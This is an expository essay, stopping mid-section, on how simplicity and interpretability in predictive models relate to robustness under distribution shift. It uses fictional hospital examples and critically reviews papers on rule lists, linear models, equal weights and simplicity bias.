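# Simplicity and robustness in interpretable AI models

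## What simplicity, interpretability and robustness mean

A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. In machine learning, a computer finds the model by searching for one that fits a collection of past cases, the training data. The search often ends in a black box: a formula too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that a company keeps secret. An interpretable model is a model whose builders have restricted it so that a person with suitable knowledge can follow how its inputs lead to its output. (A post-hoc explanation is different: it is a second, simpler account of a model that someone produces after training.)

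The restriction that makes a model interpretable is usually some kind of simplicity, such as few inputs, short rules or plain curves. Robustness means, loosely, that a model keeps working when something changes. Each term covers several properties that are easy to confuse, and a few small example models help to distinguish them.

### Three small models

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, when a patient reaches the emergency department, whether that patient will need intensive care within a day. (The hospital and its numbers are fictional.) One option is a rule list, a chain of if-then rules that a reader works through from the top, stopping at the first rule that applies:

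```
IF oxygen saturation < 90% THEN predict intensive care
ELSE IF age > 75 AND breaths per minute > 30 THEN predict intensive care, ELSE ward
```

Another is a sparse linear score, which adds up points for a handful of inputs and gives every other available input no weight at all:

```
2 points if oxygen saturation < 90%; 1 if breaths per minute > 30; 1 if age > 75
Predict intensive care at 2 points or more
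```

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the points with curves, one for each input, and adds up their heights:

```
log-odds of intensive care = −3 + f(age) + g(oxygen saturation)
f rises evenly from 0 at age 50 to 2 at age 90; g from 0 at 94% to 3.5 at 80%
```

The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of intensive care divided by the probability of no intensive care, so zero means an even chance. For an 80-year-old with a saturation of 88%, f and g each contribute 1.5, which brings the total log-odds to 0, and the GAM gives a 50% risk. The rule list and the score both simply predict intensive care. The GAM is attractive because a reader can plot f and g separately and see how each input affects the prediction.

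*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends, as a rule of thumb, rule lists for categorical data with complicated interactions and GAMs for continuous data such as large sets of medical records. It notes that scoring systems are common in medicine and criminal justice because people can memorize them.

### Two senses of simplicity

The rule list above has two rules and the score has three weights and a threshold, but they make the same prediction for every possible patient. Counting parts does not settle which is simpler, because the count depends on how someone writes the model down.

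*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many notions of simplicity into two families. Parsimony by components, usually called sparsity, means having few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or mechanisms. Parsimony by constraints, which can be called limited flexibility, means that the model could fit only a few of the patterns that data might show.

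In ordinary modelling, a model's number of parts and its flexibility tend to increase together. Adding an input to a regression adds a part and widens the set of relationships the regression can fit. But a model can have many parts and no flexibility if those parts leave nothing to adjust. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, a theory with many components and extremely precise predictions. A hospital equivalent would be a checklist of fifty danger signs, which has no flexibility because each sign is worth exactly one point and a committee chose the threshold years ago.

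Conversely, a nonlinear model with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, as the same paper points out. Suppose the hospital's model predicts intensive care whenever sin(θ × age) is positive, with age in whole years and the angle in radians. It has one input and one adjustable number, θ. With θ = −0.05, it predicts intensive care for adults aged 63 and over, which is the kind of rule a doctor would recognize. With θ = 3.15, it predicts intensive care for adults of even-numbered age and the ward for those of odd-numbered age. By a count of parts, this is about as simple as a model can be, but a small dataset would constrain it very little.

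Neither kind of simplicity guarantees that people understand a model. Dubova and colleagues mention an experiment by Soyer and Hogarth (2012) in which academic economists drew faulty inferences from a linear regression with one variable and did not notice their errors. They also distinguish understanding a model from understanding the world through it. In one demonstration they describe, the estimated relationship between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box is positive, negative or null, depending on whether the model also includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. The arithmetic is easy to follow in every version, but the coefficient alone is not enough to predict what would happen in a setting with different boxes.

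### Three kinds of robustness

An environment is any condition that can change the data, such as a hospital, a period, a population, a policy or a measuring device. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It matters which part of the data has changed. Suppose Hospital B has older patients than Hospital A, but patients with the same readings have the same risk at both. This is a covariate shift, because the inputs have changed but their relationship to the outcome has not. If patients with the same readings have a different risk at Hospital B, the relationship has changed, which is a relationship shift.

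Distributional robustness means keeping acceptable error when the environment changes. Adversarial robustness means keeping the correct output when someone alters an input within a stated limit. Algorithmic stability means that the learning procedure produces nearly the same model when the training data change slightly. Writers use "robustness" for all of these, often without saying which. Dubova and colleagues, for instance, mostly use it to mean stability under small changes to the training data.

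A model can be simple, interpretable or robust without being the other two. Suppose Hospital A has records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom went on to need intensive care. Staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too ill to move, and they did this for 90 of the 100 patients who needed intensive care and 45 of the other 900. A learning procedure that can use only one rule compares two candidates. "Portable X-ray means intensive care" makes 55 mistakes (10 missed patients and 45 false alarms), while "Oxygen below 90% means intensive care" makes 80, so the procedure picks the X-ray rule.

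That choice is stable because replacing any ten patients with ten others changes each rule's number of mistakes by at most ten. The X-ray rule would then make at most 65 mistakes and the oxygen rule at least 70, so the procedure would still pick the X-ray rule.

Hospital B uses the portable machine for everybody. Its patients are otherwise just like Hospital A's. The X-ray rule now predicts intensive care for all 1,000 of them and is wrong about 900, while the oxygen rule is still wrong about 80. So the stable choice has no distributional robustness. It has no adversarial robustness either, if the limit is one altered entry in the patient's record, since ticking or clearing the X-ray box flips the prediction. (Set the limit at two points of oxygen saturation instead and no permitted change can touch the rule, because it does not use oxygen. A claim of adversarial robustness means little without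 its limit.)

The X-ray flag is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the training environment but not elsewhere. Reporting worst-environment error, a model's highest error across the tested environments, can expose a shortcut. Here it is 90% for the X-ray rule and 8% for the oxygen rule. Medical studies more often report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting ties as half, the X-ray rule scores 0.925 at Hospital A and exactly 0.5 at Hospital B. Hospital A's records alone would not have revealed the problem, because the X-ray rule would have outperformed the oxygen rule even on new patients there.

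### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for preferring interpretable models is mainly about accuracy and checking. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She writes that when the data are structured and the features meaningful, deep networks and large ensembles of trees often perform no better than logistic regression or rule lists after the data are properly prepared.

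Her main example comes from a project to predict electrical grid failures across New York City. The records were messy and included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. With the dataset held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessing it. The most accurate predictors at the end were sparse. This is one participant's account of one project, but it is believable that a model people can read also helps them repair the dataset.

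Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a list of three rules matches its accuracy. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and she notes that with a 1% rate of typing errors, over half of the forms would contain at least one. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, since 0.99 to the power 130 is roughly 0.27. A form with three inputs would contain an error about 3% of the time. This is the closest her argument comes to a claim about robustness, and it concerns corrupted inputs, not new environments. The comparison also overstates the advantage of the shorter form, because an error in one of three inputs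 is more likely to change a prediction than an error in one of 130.

Rudin and colleagues later turned this position into numbered principles. Principle 1 holds that an interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. In their account, the typical learning task is to pick, from a permitted class, the model f that makes this sum smallest:

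$$\frac{L(f, z_1) + \dots + L(f, z_n)}{n} + C\,P(f)$$

subject to whatever hard constraints the domain requires. The z's are the n training cases, L is the loss (how badly the model does on a case), P is a penalty for being hard to interpret, and C sets the price of complexity. If the loss is the share of mistakes, the penalty is the number of rules and C is 0.01, then an extra rule earns its place only by removing more than ten mistakes per thousand patients. The one-rule limit at Hospital A was a hard constraint of the same family. The constraints need not involve sparsity. Rudin and colleagues say that sparsity is usually part of interpretability for tables of data and generally not for photographs, where a classifier that used only a few pixels would enlighten nobody.

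Principle 2 is that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. Principle 3 is that we shouldn't assume interpretability lowers accuracy, and that it often improves accuracy instead. The paper says there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" between the two across the whole process of turning data into knowledge. It does concede that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely small models. For tabular data, it suggests that the loss is often slight because many problems seem to have a large Rashomon set, meaning many models with nearly the lowest error, some of which are likely to be interpretable.

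They promise much less about robustness, and explicitly leave how it interacts with interpretability for "another day". They do say that people can troubleshoot an interpretable model far more easily when the data shift, and that without knowing a model's reasoning, it is much harder to detect whether it might generalize beyond its dataset. Both claims are about noticing failure. A doctor at Hospital B who reads "portable X-ray means intensive care" will see at once what has gone wrong, which is an advantage over a black box using the same cue, but the rule fails on 900 patients in either case. The accuracy results don't establish robustness either, because two models that are equally accurate on a fixed dataset may rely on quite different cues and perform differently once the environment changes.

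### Deriving design rules from a definition

Under Principle 1, the constraints depend on the domain. Researchers have tried to improve on this in two recent papers, which share some authors, by starting with a formal definition and working out what a model must look like to meet it.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as inference equivariance. Write m for the model, h for the user's own reasoning and τ for a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if

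$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Translating the model's answer must give the same result as translating its input and reasoning from there oneself. Checking this directly is infeasible for all but tiny models, since 100 yes-or-no inputs already have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. The paper wrongly says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is some fifty orders of magnitude larger, but there are still too many combinations to check. The paper proves that the check becomes shorter exactly when a smaller set of variables, called concepts, contains the information relevant to the task and translates soundly into the user's terms.

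Their design rules follow from that. The model should compress its inputs into concepts that keep only the variation that matters. It should align those concepts with the user's, then predict from them through small steps that each use few concepts. They use sparsity to shorten the check, but warn that too much pruning can remove concepts the task needs.

The definition does not require robust predictions, because it compares the model with its user, not with the outcome. A nurse who has learned that a portable X-ray means intensive care can reproduce the X-ray rule's output for every patient at both hospitals. The equation then holds perfectly, even though the nurse and the rule make the same errors at Hospital B. An appendix does discuss robustness, but there the term refers to whether a system's interpretability carries over from one region of inputs to another.

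*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on symmetries, which are changes that should not affect some property of the model. It begins with a user who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and sets out three premises. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means. The output must depend only on the shared concepts. The model must combine those concepts using a class of functions that the user can reason about.

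In this scheme sparsity becomes an invariance. A model leaves out concept j when shifting that concept by any amount δ has no effect:

$$f(c + \delta e_j) = f(c)$$

where c is the list of concept values and e_j points along the j-th of them. Linearity gets a similar treatment, as the property that averaging the outputs at equal steps either side of c returns the output at c. Sparsity is thus one optional restriction among many, and the authors criticize Rudin's work for making it central. That seems a little unfair, given what Rudin and colleagues say about photographs.

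The second premise makes a prediction robust only to changes in things outside the agreed vocabulary of concepts. If a model identifies an apple by its being small and round, changing the background of the image should not change the answer. But if "had a portable X-ray" is one of the agreed concepts, the premise lets it drive every prediction. The paper also reports that symmetries encouraged during training held only approximately, and only on the training distribution, while symmetries built into the architecture also held on out-of-distribution inputs. This is a useful form of robustness, but it keeps the model readable under distribution shift and implies nothing about its error.

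*The Standard Interpretable Model* is more useful for what it says about cost. Its authors call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. In their own experiment on small language models, the version that predicted the next token from 623 concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. They closed most of the gap by adding a residual, an extra component free to use whatever the concepts miss. Switching off the residual in their best design brought most of the gap back. So the restriction did remove something, and the residual put it back in a form that the concepts do not describe. They even give an expression for the loss:

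$$I(Y;Z) - I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(Y;Z \mid \hat{Y})$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Y is the outcome, Z is the full input, and Ŷ is the restricted model's prediction. The right-hand side is how much the input further reduces uncertainty about the outcome once the prediction is known.

Any such measurement applies only to the environment that supplied the data. At Hospital A, the X-ray flag on its own accounts for about 0.27 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about who will need intensive care, so by this measure it looks important. At Hospital B, where every patient has the flag, it accounts for none. A restriction that barred the flag would have removed an input that is useless at Hospital B. The one-rule limit instead kept the flag and removed the oxygen reading, which would still have worked there. Both restrictions make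 the model simpler, but they differ in what they remove and whether it would have remained useful in a new environment.

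## When a simpler model holds up better in a new environment

Restricting a model improves its predictions in a new environment when most of what the restriction removes would have stopped working there. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) express this idea as an inequality for one case, the choice between a linear model and a flexible one. Their linear model can have any number of inputs, but it is simple in that it can't represent curves, thresholds or interactions among them.

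Suppose Hospital A wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, using only age. The best straight line rises gently with age, but the actual averages follow a curve. On average, patients in the youngest and oldest quarters stay two days longer than the line predicts, and those in the middle half stay two days less. A flexible model can learn this curve, unlike a linear model. Hospital B has patients of the same ages and the same best-fitting line, but its averages may curve more, less or not at all.

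### The condition for a linear model to do better

Call the training environment s and the new one t. When the measure is squared error, no prediction can beat the average outcome among cases with the same recorded inputs. Write m_e(X) for that average in environment e. Proposition 1 in the paper makes four assumptions:

1. The inputs X have the same distribution in both environments, which rules out covariate shift.
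2. The modeller has the same collection of linear rules to choose from in both.
3. In each environment m_e(X) = ℓ(X) + g_e(X), where ℓ is a linear part that the environments share and g_e is a remainder with no linear component.
4. The outcome is Y = m_e(X) + ε_e, where the noise ε_e averages zero whatever the value of X.

Lin and colleagues write ⟨u, v⟩ for the average of u(X) times v(X), and ‖u‖² for the average of u(X) squared. They also add technical conditions to ensure that these averages are finite and that a closest linear rule exists. "No linear component" then means that ⟨g_e, q⟩ is zero for every linear rule q. The bend at Hospital A has no linear component as long as the ages are spread symmetrically, because its two ends balance. Its size is ‖g_s‖² = 4, since it is always two days in one direction or the other.

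Now take two ideal models from Hospital A. The flexible one predicts ℓ + g_s and the linear one predicts ℓ alone. In the new environment the linear model misses g_t, while the flexible model supplies g_s where g_t belongs. Their expected squared errors are therefore

$$R_t(\text{linear}) = \|g_t\|^2 + \text{noise}, \qquad R_t(\text{flexible}) = \|g_t - g_s\|^2 + \text{noise}.$$

Expanding the square gives ‖g_t‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩ + ‖g_s‖². The noise and the ‖g_t‖² terms cancel on subtraction, which leaves the result:

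$$R_t(\text{flexible}) - R_t(\text{linear}) = \|g_s\|^2 - 2\langle g_s, g_t\rangle$$

Dividing by ‖g_s‖² turns the right-hand side into 1 − 2A, where A is a transfer ratio:

$$A = \frac{\langle g_s, g_t\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}$$

The linear model has the lower error whenever A is below 1/2.

If the bend at Hospital B has the same shape but is only half a day deep, the inner product ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and A is 0.25. The flexible model's squared error is then higher than the linear model's by 4 − 2 = 2. Squaring the errors directly gives the same difference, since the flexible model is off by 1.5 days (2.25 when squared) and the linear model by half a day (0.25). If the bend is 1.5 days deep, the inner product is 3, A is 0.75, and the flexible model's squared error is lower by 2. Leaving out the bend amounts to guessing that its depth is zero, and using the old one amounts to guessing two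 days. The flexible model therefore does better when the actual depth is closer to two days than to zero, which is when A is above one half.

A can fall below zero or rise above one. If the bend turned upside down at Hospital B, A would be −1 and the flexible model's error would be 12 higher than the simpler model's. But at Hospital A the flexible model's error is 4 lower in all these cases, so a test on new patients there would always favour the flexible model.

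The proposition compares using the whole bend with using none of it, and there is a compromise. A model that keeps a fraction λ of the bend has an error that differs from the linear model's by

$$\|g_s\|^2\,(\lambda^2 - 2\lambda A),$$

which is smallest when λ equals A. With A at 0.25, the best model keeps half a day of the two-day bend and beats the straight line. So a low but positive A is an argument for shrinking the curve, and only an A of zero or less is an argument for dropping it altogether. Lin and colleagues make a similar point when they recommend considering intermediate models, such as GAMs or shallow trees. They also say that the threshold of 1/2 belongs to this particular set-up and to squared error.

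In practice, nobody knows A before seeing outcomes from the new environment. After that, it is easy to calculate. If the flexible model's error is lower by G_s at Hospital A and by G_t at Hospital B, then A = (1 + G_t/G_s)/2. For example, if the advantage shrinks from 4 to 2, A is 0.75.

### How an unrecorded factor makes a curve unstable

It may seem odd that a curve should change between hospitals while the straight line through it stays put. Lin and colleagues offer a mechanism. Suppose the outcome depends partly on a factor U that nobody records:

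$$Y = \ell_0(X) + aU + \varepsilon$$

where ℓ₀ is a stable linear part and a is the strength of U's effect. A model that has only X can do no better than to use the average of U among cases with the same X, so the best prediction becomes

$$E_e[Y \mid X] = \ell_0(X) + a\,E_e[U \mid X].$$

Even if the effect a is the same everywhere, the last term changes if X predicts U better in one environment than in another.

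In the example, let U be whether a patient lives alone, and suppose that living alone adds five days to a stay at either hospital because discharge is harder to arrange. At Hospital A, 90% of patients in the youngest and oldest quarters live alone, compared with 10% of the middle half. Living alone therefore adds an average of 4.5 days to stays in the youngest and oldest quarters and 0.5 days in the middle half. The straight line includes the overall average of 2.5 days, but not the remaining bend, which puts the youngest and oldest quarters two days above the line and the middle half two days below it.

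Around Hospital B, 60% of the youngest and oldest patients live alone, compared with 40% of the rest. The additions are now 3 days for the youngest and oldest and 2 days for the rest. Their average is still 2.5, so the line does not move, but the bend is only half a day deep. This is the case in which A is 0.25 and the flexible model does worse. Living alone has the same effect as before, but age is now a poorer predictor of who lives alone.

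Partial observation alone does not give the simpler model an advantage. If the pattern were 90% and 10% at every hospital, the bend would be reliable, and discarding it would only add error. The example also depends on half of all patients living alone at both hospitals. If the share were higher at Hospital B, the line would need to move, and the linear model would be wrong too. Hospital A could also address the problem more directly by recording whether patients live alone. Lin and colleagues note that collecting an important missing variable sometimes helps more than changing the type of model.

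### The cost of estimating a curve from limited data

Both models have so far been free of estimation error. In practice each one comes from a finite set of patients, and a different set would have given a slightly different model. Let V_L and V_F be the average squared errors that this causes in the linear and flexible models. Lin and colleagues show that, if the estimation errors are uncorrelated with what each model gets wrong in the new environment, the flexible model's extra error becomes

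$$\|g_s\|^2 - 2\langle g_s, g_t\rangle + (V_F - V_L)$$

and the linear model does better whenever

$$A < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{V_F - V_L}{2\|g_s\|^2}.$$

With ‖g_s‖² = 4 and V_F − V_L = 1.6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the bend at Hospital B is 1.3 days deep, A is 0.65. An ideal flexible model's error would then be 1.2 lower than the linear model's, but the estimated flexible model's error would be 0.4 higher.

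The condition about uncorrelated errors has two parts. The part about the linear model requires no further assumption, because that model's estimation error is linear and assumption 3 already makes it uncorrelated with g_t. The part about the flexible model is a strong assumption, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Regularization, which penalizes complexity during training, can violate it.

Suppose a penalty shrinks the learned bend from 2 days to 1.5, the real bend at Hospital B is half a day, and there is no other estimation error. The formula puts the flexible model's disadvantage at 2.25, but it is really 0.75, because the shrinkage happened to move the prediction closer to the correct value for Hospital B. So the formula can overstate the linear model's advantage, especially when the flexible model is well regularized. V_F is also not always larger than V_L.

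Noisy measurement makes curves even harder to estimate. Suppose the outcome depends on a patient's true severity Z, but the hospital records only a noisy version, X. Z and X are jointly normal and standardized, with correlation r. Any reasonable dependence on Z is the sum of a constant, a straight-line component, a quadratic component and so on. Predicting from X instead of Z multiplies the component of degree k by r to the power k. At a correlation of 0.5, the straight-line component falls to a half, the quadratic to a quarter and the cubic to an eighth.

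Lin and colleagues warn that this does not turn curves into lines, since a purely quadratic relationship stays quadratic but becomes weaker. The weakening raises the threshold above, which has the size of the curve in its denominator. For example, a purely quadratic curve whose squared size would be 4 with perfect measurement has a squared size of 0.25 at this correlation. With the same gap in estimation error of 1.6, the threshold becomes 3.7, so even a curve that carried over perfectly, with A equal to 1, would not be worth estimating.

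### Equal weights

Psychologists took the same reasoning further in the 1970s by not even estimating the weights in a linear model. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared regression with unit weighting, which requires almost no estimation. An expert picks the inputs and decides whether higher values of each predict a higher or lower outcome. The modeller then puts the inputs on a common scale and adds them with equal weight. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome for three of his datasets, with the regression weights tested on cases not used to estimate them.

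| What the models predicted | Cases | Inputs | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better for both groups of students and clearly worse for the psychiatric patients. That fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. The psychiatric data had 78 cases per input and the Illinois data had nine. The Oregon data had 37, but Dawes estimated the regression weights from half the sample, which leaves about 18.

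Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why equal weights lose so little accuracy. He credits Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) with showing that equal weights don't have to be estimated from data, that outliers cannot distort them, and that they almost never do drastically worse than regression on new cases. He then adds a theorem about how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights when the correct ones are available. If k uncorrelated, standardized inputs have true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, giving each a weight of 0.5 loses on average less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. The proof mistakenly leaves out the density of the uniform distribution, and the figure should be k/48. For three inputs, that is about 6% of the variance instead of 3%, which is still modest.

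Wainer concludes that unequal weights are rarely worth using for prediction, even in large samples. He says Einhorn and Hogarth would not use equal weights when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. The psychiatric data support their more cautious position, since equal weights explained about 12% of the variance and regression about 21%. Andreas Graefe limits the claim similarly in a later blog post that shares Dawes's title, writing that evidence since the 1970s shows fitted weights add little or nothing when the data are few and noisy and there are many inputs.

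Equal weights depend on a lot of human knowledge. Dawes says linear models work well when each input has a conditionally monotone relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value predicts a higher outcome whatever the other inputs are. Age at Hospital A does not meet this condition, because both the youngest and the oldest patients stay longer than the line predicts. Someone would have to recode age, for example as distance from the middle of the range, before a single direction would be right for it.

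These results, often cited as evidence that simple models are robust, mainly show robustness to small samples. In the student and psychiatric data, the new cases came from the same pool as the old ones, so the comparisons bear on estimation error and hardly at all on A. Both competing models were also linear, and Lin and colleagues say that this literature does not show linear models doing better in unseen environments. We can infer at most that weights not fitted to Hospital A cannot contain anything peculiar to it, although the choice of inputs still can.

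### The argument from medicine

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that constrained models are likely to perform more consistently in hospitals. Deep networks use a vast number of input variables, which he thinks makes them particularly vulnerable when a hospital changes its cameras, labelling or mix of patients. He cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many of them relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. He also cites a review by Varoquaux and Cheplygina, which found that the top models on one medical imaging benchmark gave noisy results on another. He concludes that a model with a constrained architecture or built-in medical knowledge may look less impressive on a benchmark but is likely to perform more consistently across settings.

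Grote presents this as a promise, not a finding. It is part of his wider argument that interpretable models need not be less accurate. He calls that argument empirical rather than a matter of principle, so new architectures could refute it. His own case study is a network that assesses breast lesions by comparing them with prototypes. It leaves the question open because, as he notes, nobody yet knows how the network compares with an unconstrained one.

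He also says that if interpretability did turn out to reduce accuracy, he would prefer, for clinical use, a model known to be stable over one that performs superbly under some conditions and fails badly under others. That preference is sensible when the unstable model at its worst performs below the stable model's usual level, but less so if the unstable model is still the better of the two after its performance drops.

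### Loans and intensive care

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that extra model capacity mostly fits noise in fields where the rules keep changing, such as medicine and finance, and he proposes an index for recognizing such fields. His most direct evidence comes from two re-analyses of public real-world datasets, in which he trained models on an early period and scored them on later ones without refitting.

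The first uses records from the online lender LendingClub. Lukas trained six kinds of model on 75,088 loans from 2011 and 2012 to predict which borrowers would default, then tested them on 357,907 loans from 2013 and 2014 and 668,651 from 2015 and 2016. The simplest was a logistic regression (a linear model for log-odds) with eight inputs that experts had chosen, including income, credit score and interest rate. The most flexible was a transformer, a neural network that can learn complex interactions among a table's columns. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, was between the two in flexibility.

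The transformer had the highest AUROC in the training period, 0.720, but its AUROC fell by 0.039 by 2015–2016. Gradient boosting's AUROC fell by 0.020, while the logistic regression's rose by 0.020.

The rise favours the simple model, at least over the transformer. Lukas gives the logistic regression's lowest score in any period as 0.674, so it must have reached at least 0.694 in the last one, while the transformer finished at 0.681. Their lowest scores were much closer, at 0.674 and 0.671. Gradient boosting is harder to compare. Lukas describes its training score as similar to the transformer's, and if the two were within 0.005 of each other, boosting finished at 0.695 or higher, which could put it level with the logistic regression or ahead.

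It is also unclear whether simplicity caused the rise. One of the eight inputs is the interest rate, which a lender sets according to how risky it thinks a loan is. If LendingClub became better at pricing risk over those years, the rate would have become more informative, and any model that used it would have benefited.

The second re-analysis uses MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymized records from a hospital in Boston. The task was to predict death in hospital across 68,546 intensive-care stays. Lukas trained a logistic regression on nine inputs, mostly vital signs, and a neural network on all the available numeric inputs. The middle period covers the hospital's switch to a new system of diagnosis codes.

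| Period | Logistic regression, AUROC | Neural network, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

Lukas counts this as a win for the logistic regression because its AUROC rose by 0.006 between the first period and the last, while the network's fell by 0.194. But the network ranked patients better in both later periods, as he acknowledges, and its lowest AUROC was 0.740, compared with 0.716 for the regression. Under his rule for fields with changing conditions, the model that degrades less wins, even if the other is more accurate after the shift. Taken literally, the rule would favour a model that assigned risks at random, since its AUROC would be 0.5 in every period.

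Proposition 1 shows how far apart the two standards can be. Under its assumptions, the flexible model's error rises by more than the linear model's whenever A is below 1, because the difference between the two changes is

$$2\|g_s\|^2\,(1 - A).$$

But the flexible model has the higher error in the new environment only when A is below 1/2. Between those values, it degrades more but remains better. For the bend that is two days deep at Hospital A and a day and a half deep at Hospital B, the flexible model's squared error, ignoring noise, rises from 0 to 0.25, while the linear model's falls from 4 to 2.25. Lukas's rule would rank the linear model higher, even though its error at Hospital B is nine times as large. The linear model's error falls only because Hospital B has less of the curve that the model never represented.

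The MIMIC-IV results can't be used to calculate A because they are reported as AUROC rather than squared error. They do show the same pattern, in which a large advantage in the training period shrinks to a small one later. How much it shrinks is uncertain, because Lukas describes no patients held out from 2008–2014. The 0.954 therefore appears to come from cases on which the network had trained, and a flexible network can partly memorize those. If it would have scored 0.78 on new patients from the same years, only 0.02 of its drop in AUROC would be due to time, and the rest would be ordinary overfitting. A regression with nine inputs, fitted to tens of thousands of patients, can memorize almost nothing. The transformer's training score on the loans may be inflated in the same way as the network's.

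The two intensive-care models also had different inputs, so we can't tell whether the type of model or the choice of variables made the difference. One of the nine inputs to the logistic regression is the length of the stay in intensive care, which isn't known until the stay is over, so the model could not have produced these scores at admission.

Lukas adds a simulation in which accuracy falls as capacity grows. He measures accuracy in both the original environment and the shifted one, takes the lower of the two, and averages it over 20 runs. It drops as the model gains access to more features when the stable signal is weak, but the extra features do little harm when that signal is strong. However, he defines greater capacity as the inclusion of more spurious features, which predict the outcome only in the original environment, so the simulation was almost certain to produce this result.

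It shows that shortcuts do more damage when there is little else to rely on, but it cannot show that flexibility is harmful, because the setup makes the number of misleading inputs and the model's capacity rise together. Capacity can also grow through useful inputs, as it would if the portable X-ray rule could use the oxygen reading too.

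## When a simpler model fails sooner in a new environment

A restriction makes a model less robust when it removes something that would have kept working in the new environment, such as a spare measurement, a reliable cue that takes more than one threshold to use, or a curved relationship that holds in every environment.

### Relying on one measurement

Suppose Hospital A measures each patient's temperature with five devices that always agree. A model that uses one device will make the same predictions there as a model that averages all five. A learning procedure that penalizes every extra input, as Rudin and colleagues' objective can, will keep one device and drop the other four, because they add to the penalty without correcting any mistakes.

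At Hospital B, one device reads 1 degree too high. If that is the device the model uses, its temperature is wrong by 1 degree, while the average of all five is wrong by only 0.2. In general, if device i has weight w_i and error d_i, and the weights add up to 1, the combined temperature is wrong by

$$w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_5 d_5.$$

When a single device fails, the error in the model's output is the device's error times its weight. Equal weights keep the largest weight as small as possible.

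Using more devices makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each has an independent 2% chance of reading 1 degree high, the one-device model is wrong 2% of the time and the five-device average is wrong 9.6% of the time. The expected error is 0.02 degrees in both cases. But the mean squared error, which weights large errors more heavily, is 0.02 for one device and about 0.004 for five. Averaging replaces rare large errors with more frequent small ones, which is usually better because an error of 0.2 degrees seldom changes a decision.

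Averaging doesn't protect against error if all five devices shift together. If Hospital B bought them from a manufacturer whose sensors all read 1 degree high, the average is also 1 degree high.

Extra inputs can also be shortcuts. Suppose the fifth number comes from a box on the admission form rather than a separate measurement. Staff at Hospital A copy it from a thermometer, while staff at Hospital B leave it at zero. For a patient at 37 degrees, the average at Hospital B is then 29.6, while a model that uses one real thermometer is unaffected. Grote raises this kind of worry about deep networks with vast numbers of inputs. Adding inputs therefore helps when they measure the same thing and fail separately, but we cannot tell from Hospital A's data whether they will.

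### When the simplest cue is the shortcut

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, describe an ideal classifier that resembles the five-device average. It combines a separate prediction from each available feature, so changing a few features cannot overturn the result. The neural networks they trained on the same data were much more fragile.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. It tends to find simple rules first, even though nothing restricts the network to them. Several researchers had credited this tendency, called simplicity bias, with making networks predict well on new cases. Shah and colleagues studied its effect when a dataset offers both simple and complex ways to predict the outcome.

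They built artificial datasets in which they knew how simple each feature was. Simplicity here means limited flexibility. A linear feature separates the two classes with one threshold, because positive cases lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative cases between −1 and −0.1. A five-slab feature arranges the classes in five alternating bands, so a model needs four thresholds. The main dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the class perfectly on its own.

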